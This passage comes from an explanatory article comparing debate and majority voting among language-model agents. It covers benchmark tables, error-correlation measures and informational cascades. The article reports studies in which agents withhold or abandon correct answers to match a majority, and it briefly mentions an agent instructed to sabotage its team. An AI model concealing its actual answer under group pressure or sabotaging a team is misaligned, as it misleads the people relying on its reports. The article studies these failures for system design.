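Belief falls on questions that begin with a correct minority, but the average over all questions doesn't show this because gains on questions with a correct majority offset the loss. In the example, belief rises to 80% when all five agents answer correctly, but falls to 50% when only two do and to 40% when only one does. Over the questions that begin with a correct minority, it drops from 60% to an average of 47.5%.

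The final vote also gets slightly worse, from 68.3% correct when agents vote on their first answers to 66.7% after the exchange. By then all five agents have added the same five answers to their counts, so they tend to be wrong together.

A more general argument doesn't depend on counts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same information, their messages can't add any information about the answer, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from reading them. A language model isn't an ideal reasoner and may benefit from the extra thinking that a discussion involves, but it can also do more thinking by working alone for longer or answering several times.

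### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. Each benchmark had 100 to 300 questions. In GSM8K, agents solve school mathematics problems; in HellaSwag, they choose the most likely continuation of a passage; and in HH-RLHF, they choose which of two replies people preferred. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one agent, from a vote on the agents' first answers, and from two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses.

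| Benchmark | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, one agent | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional Medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal Logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
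| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

On average, debate scores higher than a single agent but lower than a vote. Much of the gap between debate and voting comes from arithmetic. With arithmetic excluded, Qwen's debates are level with its votes (73.4% against 73.2%), while Llama's still score lower (67.2% against 69.7%). Debate is ahead in 6 of the 14 comparisons, although the paper elsewhere gives 52.4% for Qwen's debate on Formal Logic, which would put the vote ahead there too. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds.

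Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, no form of debate beat the vote on GSM8K or HellaSwag. Three GPT-4 agents gained less than one point from debate on CommonsenseQA and nothing on the other three benchmarks.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how answers are extracted. When an earlier study's program extracted them from free text, debate among Qwen agents beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When the agents had to end with the answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the advantage that earlier work reported for debate may therefore come from correct answers that the program failed to read.

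The accuracy of individual agents follows the martingale only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe it as essentially flat over five rounds, which is true on most benchmarks, but Qwen's average on Formal Logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also starts at round 1, after the agents have already had their first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen's agents were right only 54.0% of the time by then, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone, so most of the drop happened before the rounds described as flat.

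To measure how much protecting right answers would help, the researchers ran debates in which any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in an ordinary debate. This rule needs the answer key, and it rewards lucky guesses because an agent that guesses right once can't change its answer. Two rules that don't need the key did less well. One makes agents keep any answer that matches the majority, and the other makes them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the vote. Both favour the majority whether it is right or wrong, so they work against a correct minority.

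Other experiments had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with several independent answers instead. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below such stronger baselines or single agents with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so that average is weak evidence about the whole literature.

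In the same paper's test on MMLU-Pro, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated for three rounds, using about as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as 22 independent answers. The debate was right on 56.7% of questions. A vote over 16 independent answers used fewer tokens and was right on 58.1%, though the difference is within the margin of error. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A developer looking for correct minority answers after a debate would therefore have far fewer to find.

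Newer models haven't changed the result for questions that every agent sees in full. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) compared debate among Qwen3.5-9B agents with votes that used the same number of tokens, and debate didn't beat the vote on any of six benchmarks. Four copies of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.9% on GPQA-Diamond after two rounds, which wasn't measurably better than one agent.

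### Where the argument fails

The martingale result assumes that agents respond only to how many peers give each answer, but real agents also read their peers' reasoning. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents that held the right answer alone abandoned it even more often when they read that reasoning. Reasoning therefore affects the outcome, but it improves accuracy only if it favours the right answer.

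*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate raises expected belief if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. In the five-agent example, if each right answer adds 1.2 to the counts and each wrong one adds 0.8, the expected belief after one round is 64.3% instead of 60%. But when only two of the five agents are right, belief still falls, to 55%. To keep it from falling, each right answer would need 2.25 times the weight of a wrong one. Models' stated confidence may not track correctness nearly that well, and in the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, showing it to peers made no significant difference.

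Training is another way to favour right answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) models an agent that adds its own critique of the discussion to the counts of its peers' answers. If training makes this critique tend to favour the right answer, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises from round to round. An agent that can check an argument, instead of counting its supporters, would have the same advantage.

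The proof also requires agents to be alike, or at least to have the same belief on average as the peers they read. If one agent has counts of 90 to 10 in favour of the right answer and another has counts of 3 to 7, their average belief is 60%. After each reads both answers, the first agent's belief barely changes and the second's rises, so the average rises to 62%. If the counts are instead 9 to 1 and 30 to 70, the average still starts at 60%, but the first agent's belief now changes more than the second's, and the average falls to 58%. Discussion therefore helps when the agents with more accurate beliefs change them less.

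Giving agents different roles doesn't guarantee that discussion will beat voting. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to answer in roles such as doctor, mathematician and programmer. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, debate scored only 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the martingale alongside a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues that is more favorable to discussion. In Hu's theory, agents treat each message as evidence about an underlying concept. If at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any false one, discussion can amplify that answer and produce a better result than the first vote. The two theories don't contradict each other, because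 they make different assumptions about how agents respond to a right answer. Hu's theory assumes that agents can recognize a right answer as better than its rivals. That is plausible for a short proof that anyone can check, but much less so for a half-remembered fact.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should discuss only some questions. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults peers, one at a time, only when the probabilities of its words suggest that it is unsure. This uses about 1.3 times the resources of a single agent. The system has an obvious weakness in preserving correct minority views, because an agent that is confidently wrong never consults its peers.

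The martingale result also holds only when there is a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that its quality is a matter of degree, so debate may improve it. This argument isn't evidence that debate does improve it. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles, a standard measure of overlap with human summaries hardly changed.

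### When a small correct minority can grow

Unlike the counts, the model of Mansuri and colleagues allows agents to hide their answers and to be more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. Tracking a small correct minority through one round gives the withholding threshold.

When a small share $Z$ of the agents in a large group privately hold the right answer, each of them almost certainly sees a wrong majority. With probability $c$, it states the majority's answer, and it then adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. This loses a fraction $ca$ of the minority. With probability $1-c$, it states its own answer. Everyone it can see disagrees, so it reconsiders with probability $\rho$ and, if it does, ends up right with probability $r$. This loses another $(1-c)\rho(1-r)$ of the minority.

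Gains come from the wrong agents. They reconsider in proportion to the dissent they can see, and a share $(1-c)Z$ of all statements is right. Some of those who reconsider move to the right answer, which adds $(1-c)\rho r$ for every member of the minority. Putting losses and gains together gives the factor by which the minority grows in a round:

$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

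The minority grows when $\Lambda$ is greater than 1, which happens when $c$ is below $c^* = \gamma/(\gamma + a)$.

In the earlier example, with $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold was about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, $\Lambda = 1 - 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27$ and the minority grows. If they withhold 70% of the time, $\Lambda = 1 - 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83$ and it shrinks. The actual change is slightly slower because agents react to statements from the round before. Once this delay is included, the long-run factors are about 1.18 and 0.87 for the example's values of $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, and the threshold stays the same.

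When $\gamma$ is zero, there is no net movement towards the truth, as in the martingale. A correct minority then can't grow at any level of withholding. It stays the same size if all agents are candid and shrinks if some conceal their answers and then internalize the majority's. Candour is useful only when agents who hear dissent tend to move towards the truth.

Withholding matters most when the first majority is wrong. If $\gamma$ is positive, a group in which every agent is right stays right. But above the threshold, a group can settle on the right or the wrong answer, depending on the share of agents who start right. The calculation describes the worst case, in which all the wrong agents back the same answer. When they split among several wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common with fewer supporters.

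### Testing the withholding threshold

Mansuri and colleagues ran their main test on an invented hiring decision between two candidates. The task was a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favoured the weaker candidate. All five agents read a briefing that listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. The researchers controlled how many agents started with the right answer by giving between zero and three of them enough private findings to see that the stronger candidate was ahead. The others held too few. In each of three rounds, each agent stated its choice and could post one private finding, but could not argue in free text.

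The nine models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-luna, GLM-5.3-flash, Ling-3.0-flash, Nemotron-3-super, Seed-2.0-mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Mixtral-8x22B. Each received three versions of the instructions. The first told agents to answer honestly even if everyone disagreed, and added that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. The second didn't mention dissent or agreement. The third told agents that the team valued agreement, that contradicting it had negative consequences, and that the team would be judged on cohesion as well as correctness.

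Withholding rose from the first instruction to the third, and the gain from discussion shrank as the model predicts. Teams told to value cohesion failed most often. The reasoning models internalized the majority's answer so much that they were above their thresholds under all three instructions. An instruction to be honest can lower withholding, but it can't compensate for agents adopting the majority's answer in private as well.

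All six models tested gained more from discussion with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Net correction rose in each, while withholding didn't change consistently. This isn't a good reason to switch reasoning off in general, because the experiment fixed the number of agents that started right, and on ordinary questions reasoning often improves the first answers. A developer would have to compare final accuracy, since a team can gain more from discussion and still end up less accurate.

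The pattern held on two of three outside benchmarks, HiddenBench and MedEInst. HiddenBench is a set of hidden profiles in which each private clue rules out a wrong option, and MedEInst is a set of medical cases in which a single altered finding changes the diagnosis. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where one clue gives a clear reason to object, and most on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue is weak compared with the rest of the case. Withholding varied about as much between benchmarks as between instructions, so a rate measured on one kind of question may not hold for another.

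On MuSiQue, where agents must chain facts from several documents, the relation was unclear. Net correction was negative in every setting, which puts the threshold at zero, so the model predicts that no team will recover from a wrong majority. Some teams improved anyway. Mansuri and colleagues give two reasons. Wrong free-text answers are spread over many wordings instead of concentrated on one alternative, and documents that agents post stay visible to everyone.

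On all the benchmarks, the model ranked settings fairly well but underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries came when private clues reached the group, which the model does not include. The team's accuracy was roughly the share of rounds in which agents had posted enough evidence, multiplied by how often the team then used it correctly. GPT-4o-mini did better at posting evidence, and the reasoning models did better at using the evidence that was posted.

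The measured rates also need careful interpretation because the withholding count includes agents that new evidence has just persuaded. In the reasoning models, the visible evidence and the private answer already favored the majority in most of the rounds counted. When the researchers shuffled the amount of dissent agents faced, reconsideration followed dissent in only a minority of settings. So $\gamma$ measures which way answers moved but doesn't prove that dissent moved them. The threshold is most useful for comparing versions of one system. Near the threshold, the estimate falls on the correct side only about half the time.

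### Choosing between a vote and a discussion

A vote on the first answers is usually enough when every agent has the same information, the question has a definite answer, and the answer agents give most often to questions of that kind is the right one. Voting won't make a correct minority's answer win, but under these conditions debate mostly doesn't either, and it tends to erase the record of who disagreed.

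If the agents' most common answer is usually wrong, neither voting nor discussion is promising. Adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and agents who share the same misleading evidence have little basis for correcting each other. The panel needs new information or different members.

Discussion can help when agents hold different facts. In the hidden-profile test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, debate was right on 18.2% of questions, while a vote using about the same compute was right on 1.0%. Debate still did worse than guessing among the four options, and a single agent given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. He and colleagues found the same order with the much stronger Qwen3.8-27B. Two rounds of debate reached 68.8%, again better than a vote, and one agent with all the facts and a similar compute budget to their best fact-sharing groups reached 94.2%. So if all the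 facts fit into one prompt and nothing forbids sharing them, the developer should include them all in the prompt and take a vote. Discussion is for cases where this isn't possible, or where nobody knows in advance which facts matter.

Discussion can also help when an outside check favours right answers over wrong ones, such as a program that runs the code an agent proposes. The agents that only vote should then have the same check, or its benefits will be wrongly attributed to discussion when the two methods are compared.

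Where neither condition clearly holds, a trial on questions with known answers can show whether agents should discuss or only vote. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the trial supports discussion only if discussion beats a vote that uses at least as many tokens, but a vote that does equally well with fewer tokens is enough to reject it. The trial should also measure net correction, because encouraging agents to speak up won't make a small correct minority grow if net correction is zero or negative.

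Adding more rounds of discussion rarely helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if the subversion rate $s$ and the correction rate $r$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches $r/(r+s)$ whatever its starting value. With a subversion rate of 30% and a correction rate of 40%, that limit is 57%, so a panel that starts at 67% loses accuracy with every round.

In the online shop case, four agents have read the same incident report and can only repeat their interpretations of it, while Agent 1 has the server log. Sending that log to the other four before they answer would probably do more to support the certificate explanation than several rounds of argument about the report.

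## Choosing which agents sit on the panel

Five copies of one model that read the same incident report will tend to misread it in the same way. Their errors are correlated, meaning they are wrong on the same questions more often than independent agents would be. Such a panel has fewer separate opinions than members, and on some questions it has no correct minority to preserve.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

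Suppose that each of five agents is right 60% of the time. On 30% of questions they all give one shared answer, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other 70% they answer independently. Voting doesn't help on the shared questions, because it counts one answer five times. On the rest it reaches the 68.3% that five independent voters would reach. The panel's accuracy is therefore

$$0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.683 = 0.658$$

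or 65.8%. Adding agents improves only the independent part, which can contribute at most 0.70, so no number of agents can pass 0.18 + 0.70, or 88%. On the remaining 12% of questions every agent gives the same wrong answer. In the panel of five, nobody is right on 12.7% of questions, compared with 1.0% if the agents were fully independent.

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions) and every pair among $n$ agents has the same $\rho$, then

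$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In the example $\rho$ is 0.3, so five agents count as 2.3 independent votes, and an unlimited number would count as 3.3.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine accuracy. Suppose instead that the agents share no answers, but each is right 86.8% of the time on half the questions and 33.2% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 60% and $\rho$ is still 0.3, but a vote among five agents is right only 59.5% of the time. A very large panel is right only 50% of the time, because it gets the harder half wrong.

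Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. That rate limits the accuracy of every method that picks one of the members' answers, so a developer should measure it directly on questions with known answers.

### How alike the errors of different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Counting only shared errors keeps two accurate models from seeming alike just because both are usually right. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options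 at random. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

More accurate models made more similar errors. Sharing a developer or an architecture also raised agreement, but the link with accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for both. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for sharing a developer. A panel of the most accurate models available may therefore be among the most redundant.

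Kohli (2026) reports similar results in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, about the same as its best member (71.8%). If the models had kept the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

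Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that even 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar questions.

Despite these shared errors, at least one agent on the panel usually has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

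Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often a real correct minority exists, because some models will guess the right option. Chen found that for each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one model answered correctly. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10. A developer whose agents will write free-form answers should test them on free-form questions.

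### Ways to make agents differ

Agents built on one model can make very similar choices even when almost anything is allowed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

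None of these choices was wrong, so they are evidence that agents choose alike, but not that they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's explanation applies to both, however: agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

Using different models has the best evidence. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one strong model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula above, five answers would count as 1.2 and 1.9 votes, respectively. With three answers each, the mixed panel beat the single-model panel by only 2.7 percentage points on average, and its 2.0-point lead on mathematics problems wasn't statistically significant. Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee variety either. Kohli's pairs of models from different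 developers had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same developer.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) compared ways of combining rough numerical estimates, such as how much of something people consume in a year, from 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with panels that each used copies of just one of them, but didn't beat the panel that used copies of the best one.

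Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, is the easiest method, but it barely helped. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0, the agents' estimates spread out more than fourfold, but the panel's error changed by about 1% at most. If a model typically estimates a quantity ten times too high, a higher temperature scatters its answers around that wrong value. In Kohli's panel, the effective number stayed at 2.2 with a higher temperature or a reworded prompt, and fell to 1.9 when the agents were asked to reason step by step.

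The evidence for assigning personas to agents is weak. In the role experiment with Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, professional roles raised the vote's score on medical questions by three percentage points, or about eight questions, and made no real difference on school mathematics. Giving agents different ways of working may help more than giving them different personas. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent its own template for breaking a problem into parts, the panel's error fell by 4.6%, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested.

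Giving agents different information most directly addresses the cause of shared errors. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to act less alike, though it didn't test this. The gain should come from new evidence, not from dividing up what the developer already has. For the failed online shop, all five agents could receive the incident report, and then one could search the server logs while another tried to reproduce the failure.

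### Members of unequal ability

The search for variety can bring in weaker agents, and a majority vote gives them the same weight as stronger ones. Suppose that one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all independently. The two weaker agents are both wrong when the strong one is right on 14.4% of questions, and both right when it is wrong on 3.6%. The vote is therefore right only 79.2% of the time. In general, adding two equally good, independent agents to one that is right with probability $p$ helps only if their own accuracy $q$ satisfies

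$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one agent on a three-agent panel is right 90% of the time and the other two are equally accurate, those two must each be right more than 75% of the time for a majority vote to be more accurate than the strong agent alone. This threshold assumes independent errors, and it can be higher when errors are correlated.

Wynn and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU alone. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions each mixed panel answered correctly.

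| Panel | Best member alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 82.6 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 82.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 82.6 | 65.8 | 58.8 |
| One of each | 82.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 55.6 | 40.0 | 28.0 |

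The vote alone accounts for most of the loss wherever GPT-4o-mini is outnumbered. Debate recovered some of it in two of those three panels but made the third worse. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the scores of all seven mixed panels, and on GSM8K it raised four and lowered three. Each test used 100 questions, repeated five times, so differences of one or two points mean little.

The problem persists with stronger models. Chen formed every possible panel of three from 15 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap ones. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on an easier mix of questions. Kim (2026) ran a similar test with 30 models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of three-model panels, although every panel had questions that the best member got wrong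 and another member got right.

The same study shows why a developer shouldn't simply choose the models that disagree most. Weak models are often wrong, so they often disagree with the others, and common measures of diversity mostly reflected how inaccurate the members were. Once the analysis controlled for accuracy, the most dependable guide was how often two members were wrong on the same question, and even that had only a modest effect.

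A weaker model can improve a panel if it replaces a redundant one. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models in their pool and replaced at most two. The models they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Panel accuracy nevertheless rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%. When a developer searches through many combinations, some will do well by luck, so the developer should check the chosen panel on new questions.

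Ability also affects who persuades whom. In Choi, Kim and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents argued for or against policies such as a universal basic income, and a neutral GPT-4o agent chose the more persuasive side after each of three turns. When one agent built on a large model faced two built on smaller ones, the neutral agent sided with the large-model agent in about 62% of turns. When the models were equally capable, it sided with the pair about as often. These topics have no correct answer, so the result concerns influence rather than accuracy. It suggests that a strong agent could win support for a minority view whether or not that view is correct.

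However, a team doesn't reliably defer to its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss questions for four rounds, using models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. Telling the team which agent had the most expertise on a question didn't close the gap. In earlier research, human teams generally matched their expert once they knew who it was.

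The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents looked for a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse. But compromising also limited the damage from an agent told to sabotage the team, so training agents to defer would weaken that protection. A developer who already knows which model is best at a kind of question should probably use that knowledge when combining the answers, instead of expecting the agents to apply it during discussion.

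### How group size changes the outcome

Adding agents can change which answer a group settles on, even when all of them run the same model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Agents remember only their own recent rounds, and play continues until everyone uses the same word. The researchers recorded how four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) respond to each possible memory, then used those responses to simulate populations of up to thousands of agents.

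Interaction within the groups could strengthen their members' initial preference, reverse it, or create one where agents had none. For example, given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote in announcing the study that populations can reach opposite outcomes just because one is larger than the other.

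Larger populations were also more predictable. A word that gains an early lead by luck can take over a small group, but in a large enough group early luck averages out, and the word that the model's reactions favour always wins. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The naming game rewards agents for matching and has no correct answer, so these thresholds don't carry over to a panel that answers factual questions, though the mechanism might. If agents' reactions to one another favour a wrong answer, a small panel will sometimes avoid it by chance, and a larger one will do so less often.

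A larger group does not seem to weaken the pull of the majority either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that this pull stayed level or grew slightly as groups of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini agents went from 20 to 500 members. Larger teams also compromised more in the study by Pappu and colleagues, although larger teams did better on the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues. Developers should therefore test a panel at the size they plan to use. There may be little reason to make it large, since five of Kohli's nine models supplied, on average, 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

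## Collecting independent first answers and limiting who sees them

If agents answer one after another and each reads the earlier answers first, a later agent may never state what its own evidence suggests. Even a varied panel can then lose its differences before anyone records them. This can happen in a shared chat or a chain of reviewers. The usual form of multi-agent debate avoids it by collecting first answers separately.

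### How two early errors can decide the outcome

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how informational cascades can form even among people who reason perfectly and have no wish to fit in. A cascade begins when a person does best to ignore their own information and follow the choices of those before them.

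Suppose each of the five agents investigating the online shop has examined a different piece of evidence, and each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the right cause. Agents 1 and 2 have misleading evidence, while agents 3, 4 and 5 have evidence for the certificate. The agents answer in order, see only the earlier answers, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced.

1. Agent 1 follows its evidence and answers "database".
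2. Agent 2's evidence agrees, so it also answers "database".
3. Agent 3 infers that agent 1 had evidence for the database, which cancels its own evidence for the certificate. Agent 2's answer then tips the balance, although only slightly, because agent 2 might have tossed a coin. Agent 3 puts the probability of "database" at 53% and gives that answer.
4. Agents 4 and 5 know that agent 3 would have answered "database" whatever its evidence, so they learn nothing from it. They are in the same position as agent 3 and do the same.

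The panel is unanimous for "database", although sealed answers would have given "certificate" a majority of three to two.

If each agent's evidence is right with probability $p$, the chance that a long line of agents ends in a wrong cascade is

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 36.8%, so even an endless line of agents settles on the right answer only 63.2% of the time. When five agents answer in turn, the majority is right on 63.0% of questions, compared with 68.3% when they answer separately. All five agree on the wrong answer on 28% of questions when they answer in turn, compared with 1% when they answer separately.

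*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and all of them start out thinking that A is 51% likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine have private tips that B is better, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so the second person falls back on the slight initial preference and also picks A. That choice gives the third person no new information, and all hundred end up in A. If the second person had ignored the first person's choice and followed their own tip, everyone afterwards would have chosen B.

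Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the line might therefore agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Sealed first answers extend this rule to the whole panel and make it more likely that somebody finds the right answer. In Banerjee's model, a group of any size can miss the right option entirely if its members choose in turn, but someone in a large enough group will find it if they choose independently.

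Cascades form because people see choices without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if everyone could see all the earlier evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would reverse the group's choice. A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little evidence. In the shop example, a new public clue in favour of the certificate would need to be right only slightly more than 53% of the time for agent 4 to follow its own evidence again. Language models may not revise their answers so readily, but it still makes sense for agents to post the log or error message along with their verdict.

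*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports very strong cascades when large models deliberate in sequence. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. The paper concludes that later agents repeat the first agent's decision. Near-total agreement could also mean the models would have given the same answer separately, so developers should check by running them separately.

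*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that social influence can produce a cascade only if agents' choices also feed back into what later agents see. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies this feedback in agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far a post would spread, but only if they captured how the agent responded to the number of contacts who had shared it. Sharing posts differs from answering questions, but a developer could similarly test one agent by showing it different numbers of earlier answers.

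### What exchanging estimates does to people

Experiments on people show that exchanging answers can reduce disagreement without reducing error. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, five times in a row. Between attempts, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. When students saw the others' estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate.

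Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on who sees whose estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate, because people with better estimates revised them less. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth.

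Both experiments used numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A panel choosing between "database" and "certificate" can't benefit that way, but it can still gain if its agents hold on to their answers more firmly when they are right.

### Independent drafts, voting and consensus

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested independent first answers with language models. Their standard panel had three copies of Llama 3, a 2024 model, each with an automatically generated expert persona. The agents spoke in turn, and later speakers tended to polish the first agent's draft.

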